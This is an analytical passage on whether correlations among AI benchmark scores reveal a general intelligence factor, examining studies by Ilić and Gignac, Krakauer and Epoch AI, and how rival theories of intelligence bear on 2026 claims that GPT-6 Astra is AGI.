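Researchers' choice of tasks cannot explain every similarity between animals. Someone who compares birds and bats only by how well they fly has chosen what to measure, but both animals still have to stay in the air. Similarly, a raven and an ape that solve the same problem have both met its demands. The choice of tasks does affect how alike the animals seem overall, so a stronger case for a shared kind would need similarities that nobody selected in advance.

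Some abilities that people group together as intelligence also do not always occur together in birds. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina cite experiments on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour was not associated with inventiveness, skill or speed at solving problems, or brain size. Holekamp and Miikkulainen list separate achievements of octopuses, but the list does not show whether an octopus that is good at one is usually good at the others. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* adds that animals may rely more on learned associations where people look for rules. If so, an animal and a person could pass the same test by thinking in very different ways.

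## Evidence from the scores of AI systems

Researchers can test AI models in far greater numbers than ravens or octopuses. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, as a subtest. If models that score higher on one benchmark, such as law questions, also tend to score higher on others, such as programming, a general factor appears, as it did in the scores of Spearman's schoolboys.

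### Language models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests of subjects such as law, medicine, history and mathematics. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 the paper cites for human test batteries. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

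Part of the difference from humans comes from the testing. Models do not get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests contain less random error. The twelve tests also resembled one another more than the parts of a good IQ test do. But neither reason seems to explain the whole difference. The six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales also resemble one another, but they correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

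A more serious problem is that many of the models are related. Developers often train an existing model a little further or merge two models into one. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed those with very similar scores or names, leaving 591, but two models with different names can still have the same origin. If most of the 591 derive from a few dozen originals, the study has far fewer than 591 independent data points.

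The factor was strong even though the models solved, on average, only 18% of a set of school mathematics problems.

Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned to do. An intelligence test should contain unfamiliar problems, but a model's vast training text may have included similar ones. Models also often failed to apply what they had learned to new cases, and the twelve tests included no spatial problems and no good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar material. The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised a similar objection in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson's programmers had built it for that one game, so Detterman proposed giving computers new IQ tests that nobody had prepared them for.

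Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the changing population of AI systems. The results are also less opposed than they look, because comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning in the study of 29 models. A general factor might therefore explain the correlations among the three factors, as it did with Thurstone's primary abilities.

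### The general factor over time

Krakauer examined whether the general factor changed as developers built new kinds of models. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, because the older models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting results on the older benchmarks. Nineteen models have scores on the same five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among these models, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance in scores.

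Some of that 90% is simply progress. Early models did badly at everything and later ones did well at everything, which would make any two benchmarks correlate. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. A model that scored 70% when the line predicted 60% for its release date would count as +10. The distances still correlated positively for every pair of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component accounted for 77% of their variance. The formula for equal correlations gives the same result:

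(1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 77%.

So steady progress doesn't fully explain the general factor. But subtracting a straight-line trend removes only steady change, and models released at the same time can still differ in size and cost.

Krakauer also analysed the models of each period separately. The table shows the share of variance that the first component accounts for, with the number of models in brackets. The set of four benchmarks leaves out advanced science.

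| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4) | – |

The last group includes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the 64% is based on only four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. It would typically account for about 60% even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated. The 64% therefore cannot show that the general factor has weakened, or even that these models have one. It shows only that these four models' scores are less strongly correlated across benchmarks than those of earlier groups.

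The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, with seven models in each group. Krakauer attributes it to developers choosing different designs after a period when they all built larger versions of the same kind of model. He argues that progress over time cannot explain the fall, because each period is short. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one about six, and scores in competition mathematics were rising by 34 percentage points a year. Progress could therefore have inflated the 92% more than the 77%.

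The models may also have become more alike in ability. Suppose each benchmark measures one general ability plus an independent error with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 among the earlier models, any two benchmarks correlate at 9/10 = 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92% of the variance. If ability has a variance of 2.5 among the later models, the correlation is 2.5/3.5 = 0.71, and the first component accounts for 77%. The whole fall could therefore occur without the models becoming more specialised. This is realistic because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ.

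Krakauer suggests that the meaning of general ability has changed too, since models can now use tools such as code interpreters for routine procedures. His evidence is that the benchmarks' weights in the general component shift when one model, DeepSeek V3, joins the sample. But the shift is only 6.4 degrees, and removing that model again produces a shift nearly as large. The benchmarks were also designed for models without tools, so the scores are weak evidence of how models use them.

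### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the correlations between benchmarks to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI can compare two models that share no benchmarks by using other models that were tested on some of the same benchmarks as each of them. Examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers in the same way.

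The method comes from educational testing. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope α for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the observed scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4 and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

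Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The forum post *General capability* argues that the intervals between scores depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models in the index. The highest score listed in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* is 173. Opus 4.5 ranked second when Anthropic released it in November 2025, but its score of 152 now puts it 65th out of 248 models. On a benchmark where Opus 4.5 is expected to score 50%, a model at 173 should score 84% if the slope is 0.08 and 99% if it is 0.21.

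Hong also tested six models, including the two leaders, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. A high ECI therefore does not guarantee good work. The index could still predict performance at work, as *g* does in humans, if models with higher scores do the work better. Knowing that all six fell short does not show whether they do.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad underlying capability. But the formula assumes that one number is enough to describe each model, so the index cannot by itself show that a general capability exists. The evidence for a general capability is how well that number predicts each model's scores on individual benchmarks.

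### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the single number predicts individual scores very well, then examines what that number misses. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight. Half is much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably because the benchmarks were more varied and all dated from 2023 or later. The analysis also filled in missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This may have strengthened the general component, since it assumes that models that score similarly on some benchmarks will score similarly on others.

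A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks (those that take many steps on one's own, such as operating a computer) but relatively poor at vision and very difficult mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness".

Newer scores show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than their overall scores would suggest. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their overall level. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares two later models:

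| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower in software engineering, so which of them was more capable depended on how much weight each kind of task was given. The weighting matters in this comparison because their scores were so close. Both scored more than 30 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no reasonable weighting would put them below it.

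Even if AI were improving much faster at mathematics than at programming, these separate scores would not show it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Why the scores correlate

Krakauer mentions that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that nearly all of them share the transformer design. Either could help explain the general factor, but only if the models differ in some related way, because a cause that affects all models equally cannot explain why some are better than others at almost everything. If every pupil in a class has the same textbooks, the books help to explain what the class knows, but not why the same pupils come top in both history and geography. The models must differ in how much text they learn from, how good it is, or how well they learn from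 it.

Models differ in size, which researchers measure by the number of parameters, the values that a network learns in training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, removing its influence would still leave most of the factor's variance (1 − 0.54² = 71%). The factor would then account for about 57% of the remaining variance in the tests, compared with 66% before.

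An experiment that changes only a model's size is more informative about causes. Ilić and Gignac mention one in which researchers tested versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, although not in a straight line on every test. So increasing size can raise many scores at once, even among models from the same developer.

Release date has a similar effect, because later models usually use more computing power and better training methods. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks with results from many years tend to correlate more highly. One of the 17 covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Krakauer's 77% is the best evidence that a general factor remains after the effect of steady progress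 is removed.

A factor that survives these corrections could still have either of two sources, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so whatever improves it makes a model better at all of them. In the contingent case, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. If one developer spends $10 million each on improving its model at law, mathematics and programming, and another spends $2 million on each, the first developer's model will probably be better at all three, even if nothing it learned about law helped it to program.

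AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, so a developer who wanted another skill had to start again. Early language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. In today's systems, correlations between benchmarks in different fields are nearly as high as those within a field, with a median of 0.68 compared with 0.79. A general ability could explain this, but developers who invest in every field would produce the same pattern.

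The Claudiness component is weak evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for this case, although they might spend the money even if training on one task improved others.

Krakauer tried to distinguish a shared mechanism from an accident of the sample by removing the general component and looking at the correlations that remained. On five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and he takes this as evidence that models trade one ability for another. But removing the general component almost inevitably produces such a result, so it is not evidence of a trade-off. When the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the component is like subtracting each model's average score,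 and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

The pairs of benchmarks that still correlate are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science remained positively correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. Krakauer argues that such groups reflect real mechanisms if they last from one period to the next. The correlation between competition mathematics and advanced science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods, while the contrast between school mathematics and advanced science stayed about the same. He calls the verdict mixed. Even that is uncertain with seven models in each period, and a lasting group would be evidence of an ability narrower than general intelligence.

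Epoch AI proposes a better test. Researchers could take an unusual task that no developer has trained a model to do, and check whether performance on it correlates with general capability. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation, because it would not come from developers working to improve that skill. However, outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks of deliberately unfamiliar puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-3, are attempts to solve this problem.

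Developers could also run an experiment that is impossible with children: copy one model several times, train each copy further in a different subject, and test every copy in all the subjects. If training mostly improves a single ability, every copy should improve in every subject. If the abilities are separate, each copy should improve only in the subject it was trained in. Uneven gains in related subjects would fit better with mutualism, in which improving one ability helps improve others.

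### What would count as a common ability

Larger models tend to do better on many tests, but size is not an ability, just as brain volume is not. To show that machines have a common ability, researchers would need to find a process inside the networks that contributes to very different tasks, including tasks that developers did not train for. Some models would have to carry out this process better than others, and those differences would have to account for much of the general factor.

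The claim that a single process underlies performance on many different tasks is easier to test in machines than in people, because engineers can alter one part of a network and repeat the same test. Researchers would need to show both that damaging the process lowers scores on a wide range of tasks and that strengthening it raises them. Evidence from damage alone would not be enough, because a model that could no longer parse English would fail almost every written benchmark, even though parsing English is not general intelligence.

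Finding such a process in AI models would give limited support to the idea of a general ability in humans, because it would show that one process can underlie many kinds of thinking, though human brains might still work differently. The general factor in their scores gives much less support on its own. Models learn from text that people wrote and take tests that people designed, so models and people could show similar patterns of scores without having similar minds.

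The scores of AI systems mainly give another reason not to infer a single ability from a general factor. Differences in size, release date and spending can all make one model better than another at many tasks, so even a factor that accounts for 90% of the variance may not reflect a single ability.

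## What each view implies for claims about AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). He had already announced AGI once that year, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

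The AGI Society, which runs a conference on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. The society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and concluded that none is generally accepted. Astra's results were also uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation.

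Within days of the announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Independent experts had not yet examined it when the AGI Society wrote. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined work of several systems. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived therefore has to say which system has it.

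### Astra's two scores on one test

Even a single model's result on a single test can depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players receive no instructions and must discover both the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games solved.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes two set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and its best score was 99.9%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score. The two best scores came from different settings for how long the model reasons. With the maximum setting in both set-ups, Astra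 scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the set-up alone made a difference of about 36 percentage points.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long histories. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

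Astra's two scores are both valid measurements of the same network with different kinds of memory. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move and had only their own notes would play worse too. The people ARC Prize tested had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking, so neither set-up matches theirs exactly. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up to test every company's models the same way, and it expects that a future AGI could solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% score is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do in practice.

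Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, compares this with a reaction norm in biology. Plants with the same genes grow to different heights in different soils, so a biologist records height for each soil instead of giving one figure for the genes. The essay recommends doing the same for AI models.

Whether Astra passes also depends on the pass mark. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the games in Astra's test were about as hard, Astra scored above the average tester even with the standard set-up, but well below full marks. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI based on either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games are small closed worlds with fixed rules.

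### Scoring machines against an educated adult

Another approach is to test a system on each ability in a theory of human abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as the standard. To count as AGI, a system must match or exceed such a person in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They draw ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and make each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

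GPT-5's ability profile is very uneven, which its total doesn't show. It earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other seven abilities, and none for storing new long-term memories. Its total therefore depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. If memory storage were left out, it would score 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile.

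They also compare overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. That comparison doesn't fit their total score well, because the total lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If the weakest ability set the limit, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, since neither could store long-term memories. The total works better as an index than as a measurement of one quantity.

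The method assumes that abilities identified in people are the right ones for describing machines. Psychologists derived the theory from differences between people, who all acquire knowledge by remembering what they learn. GPT-5 earned nine of the ten points for general knowledge and none for memory storage, because it acquired its knowledge in training and could not add to it afterwards. It had one ability without the other, although the two depend on each other in people. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which many graduates would probably not achieve.

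Developers can partly make up for a model's poor memory storage by letting it reread long records of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness. Brockman disagrees in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thinks it matters little whether a system's memories are in its network or in its notes, as long as it learns and adapts as people would expect.

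If general intelligence is a functional kind, Brockman is right that the mechanism doesn't matter in itself. But then the notes have to do everything that memory does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the notes fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers can test that claim without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

### The argument that AGI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* seven months before Astra's release, argues that it does. As Erika Johnson summarises the argument in an article for the University of California, general intelligence requires ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and more than a superficial grasp of each. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, since individual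 people lack some of these too.

Chen and colleagues then consider three kinds of evidence, each more demanding than the last. The first is ordinary conversation, and in March 2025 judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models meet the first two standards, and that people would credit a human with general intelligence on the same evidence.

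They answer several objections by comparing language models with people. Models state falsehoods, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move and was no less intelligent for it. Goldfeder and colleagues think language is not enough, and cite Steve Wozniak's proposal that a machine should be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Hawking could not have made the coffee himself, although he could have told someone else how to.

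The comparison with people is less reliable for abilities that nobody has tested. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember tomorrow what a teacher told her today, so nobody needs to test her memory. GPT-5's profile shows that this inference can fail for a machine, which makes the same medal weaker evidence of a machine's wider abilities.

Chen and colleagues could reply that humans happen to have lasting memory but intelligence does not require it, since people with severe amnesia can still reason. Their argument thus assumes that some abilities are essential to general intelligence and others are not, whatever the mind is made of.

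*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines a similar claim, that generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper finds that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported this claim only under definitions based on performance. Definitions based on a profile of human abilities or on efficient learning did not support it, and economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The paper concludes that these definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about what AI can do may never settle the dispute.

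Only Aguilera Briones scored the definitions, and another person might score them differently. The conclusion also applies mainly to systems with uneven abilities. A machine that outperformed people at every task, learned faster than they did and cost less to employ would satisfy all the definitions. More capable systems could therefore end much of the disagreement even if nobody changed their definition.

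### Doubts about the term itself

Some critics think the term "AGI" misleads people regardless of what the systems can do. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that it has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit their economic interests. They mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject profit as a criterion, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

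Hanna and Bender object most strongly when people infer from a program's skill at predicting words that AI will cure diseases, reduce homelessness or solve climate change. Their description of chatbots as proficient at one thing no longer fits a model like Astra, which can play unfamiliar games, prepare tax returns and lay out circuit boards. But they are right that these abilities are not evidence that AI will reduce homelessness, which depends on housing, money and politics as well as reasoning.

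A company's financial interest in a definition of AGI is a reason to have someone else choose and grade the test, as with any product, but it does not make the definition wrong.

### Arrival under each of the five views

If a single general ability lies behind performance on many tasks, how much of it a machine has is a matter of fact, and a machine could have it before anyone noticed. People would still have to choose how much counts as AGI, because humans have different amounts. "The human level is an arbitrary point," the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Success in one field would predict success in any other that depends on the ability. But the realists' evidence comes from humans and other animals, and the correlations between AI benchmarks could have other causes, such as developers' spending.

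On the realist view, "far more intelligent than humans" means having far more of the general ability. IQ cannot express how much more, because it is based on rank among people. An IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 77 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, so no human results could establish what such a score means. A realist would need a unit that does not depend on rank.

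If the g factor is instead a by-product of many abilities, there is no single ability that a machine could gain to become generally intelligent. Suppose a machine reaches human level in general knowledge in 2023, in mathematics in 2025 and in long-term memory in 2029. Those dates are facts, but the date of AGI depends on how many of the three abilities the definition requires. It is 2025 if a majority is enough and 2029 if all three are needed.

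Mutualism leaves room for a more definite date. In the earlier example of sixteen abilities that help one another grow, each with a limit of 3 on its own, every ability ends at

3 / (1 − 15*M*),

where *M* is the strength of the help. The final level is 12 if *M* is 0.05 and 30 if *M* is 0.06. If abilities in machines helped one another like this, slightly stronger links could produce a large rise in all of them, and researchers could date the rise without choosing a pass mark. Nobody has shown that AI systems develop in this way.

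Whether success at one task carries over to others would then depend on how the system acquired its abilities. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks learning to predict text forces a model to learn a great deal about the world, so language leads to other abilities. In people, brain damage can destroy language but leave mathematical and chess ability intact. Both claims can be true because models and people learn differently.

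Curry makes intelligence relative to an interpreter, so on this view Brockman and a sceptic can both be right if they value different problems. Brockman's remarks come close to this. He calls AGI "this blurry thing" that people define for themselves, and expects that Astra, or the model before or after it, will cross "most people's AGI threshold". A survey could show when that happens. But people can still be mistaken about what Astra can do, and they need to say which problems they have in mind, which Huang did not do. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

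Interpretivism implies nothing about whether success in one field carries over to another, since that depends on the abilities themselves. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than humans for one interpreter and not for another, unless it was far ahead on every problem anyone values.

On Legg and Hutter's scale, every agent has a score, and general intelligence doesn't begin at any particular point. People have to choose a threshold for AGI, perhaps the score of a typical adult. Once they have also chosen a reference machine, whether a system scores above the threshold is a mathematical fact, although nobody can calculate the exact score. Success in one environment predicts little about an agent's overall score. Deep Blue, for example, excelled at chess but scores low. Superintelligence is also a position on the scale, but the scale has a maximum. If humans scored half the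 maximum, nothing could be more than twice as intelligent as they are.

LeCun and his co-authors expect that AGI in the literal sense will never arrive, because no finite system is general. They call the educated-adult definition inconsistent, since it treats the range of human abilities as general. They also reject OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because the list of tasks to check would keep growing. Majumdar similarly dismisses "human-level" as a "sociological comparison". A claim about specific tasks can still become true on a particular date. On this view, success carries over only between tasks with a common structure, and a machine can be superhuman at chess, or at learning new tasks, without ranking higher on any general scale.

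| View | Is there a fact about when AGI arrives? | Does success in one field predict success in others? | Is "far more intelligent than humans" a position on a scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real general ability | Yes, once people choose how much counts | Yes, where tasks depend on the ability | Yes, but IQ has no suitable unit |
| A by-product of many abilities | For each ability; an overall date needs a rule | Only where abilities share processes or help one another | No, except on an index that people construct |
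| A standing granted by human judges | For each interpreter | No prediction | Only for a given interpreter |
| A property definable for any agent | Yes, for a given reference machine and pass mark | Not from one environment; a high total requires wide success | Yes, with a maximum |
| Nothing is generally intelligent | Only for a named set of tasks | Only where tasks have a common structure | No, only for particular tasks or speed of learning |

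### Forecasts from specific abilities

People who disagree about every row of the table can still agree about what a system will do. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited access to the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. These decisions depended on what Astra could do to computer networks and would have been the same without the term AGI.

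Hendrycks and colleagues list other systems that could matter before or after AGI arrives, including AIs that can engineer a pandemic, attack power grids or carry out AI research without people. A government that waited for AGI before preparing for these could be too late. The evaluation organisation METR tracks abilities relevant to AI research for a similar reason. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so naming a specific ability does not guarantee a good test of it.

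Some useful measures do not concern a model's intelligence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The effects of AI on work also depend on how well it performs particular tasks. Suppose a firm wants to automate a procedure with ten steps. If a system succeeds at each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete the procedure about 60% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it will complete the procedure about 90% of the time. The firm also needs to know what the system costs and whether its staff will catch the errors, but it doesn't need to know whether the system is generally intelligent.

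Microsoft and OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about their own contract. According to Huxiu, the October 2025 terms required OpenAI to share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced that condition with a fixed date, 2030, which leaves much less to argue about than a panel's verdict on a disputed concept.

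### What is lost without a general scale

Specific tests cover only the tasks someone thought to test. Employers hire graduates for jobs that don't resemble any exam because they expect people who learn one thing well to learn others. A general scale of intelligence would allow the same kind of prediction about machines. Without one, every new use needs its own test, and an ability nobody looked for may surprise people.

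Benchmarks in different fields correlate substantially, so a model's score on an overall index helps predict how it will do on a test it has not yet taken, even if the index measures no single ability. But if the correlations exist because developers improve each ability separately, the predictions will be least reliable for tasks that no developer has worked on, which are the tasks where people most need them.

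Someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence can argue that a superintelligent machine, one far above humans on that scale, would outdo them at persuasion, military planning and everything else that takes intelligence. Without the scale, each of these claims needs separate evidence. The conclusion could still be alarming, because a machine that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion might do great harm even if it was poor at other things.

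Companies that want to slow down together could also use a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. But loss does not depend on the later stage, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a limit based on loss alone would treat them alike.
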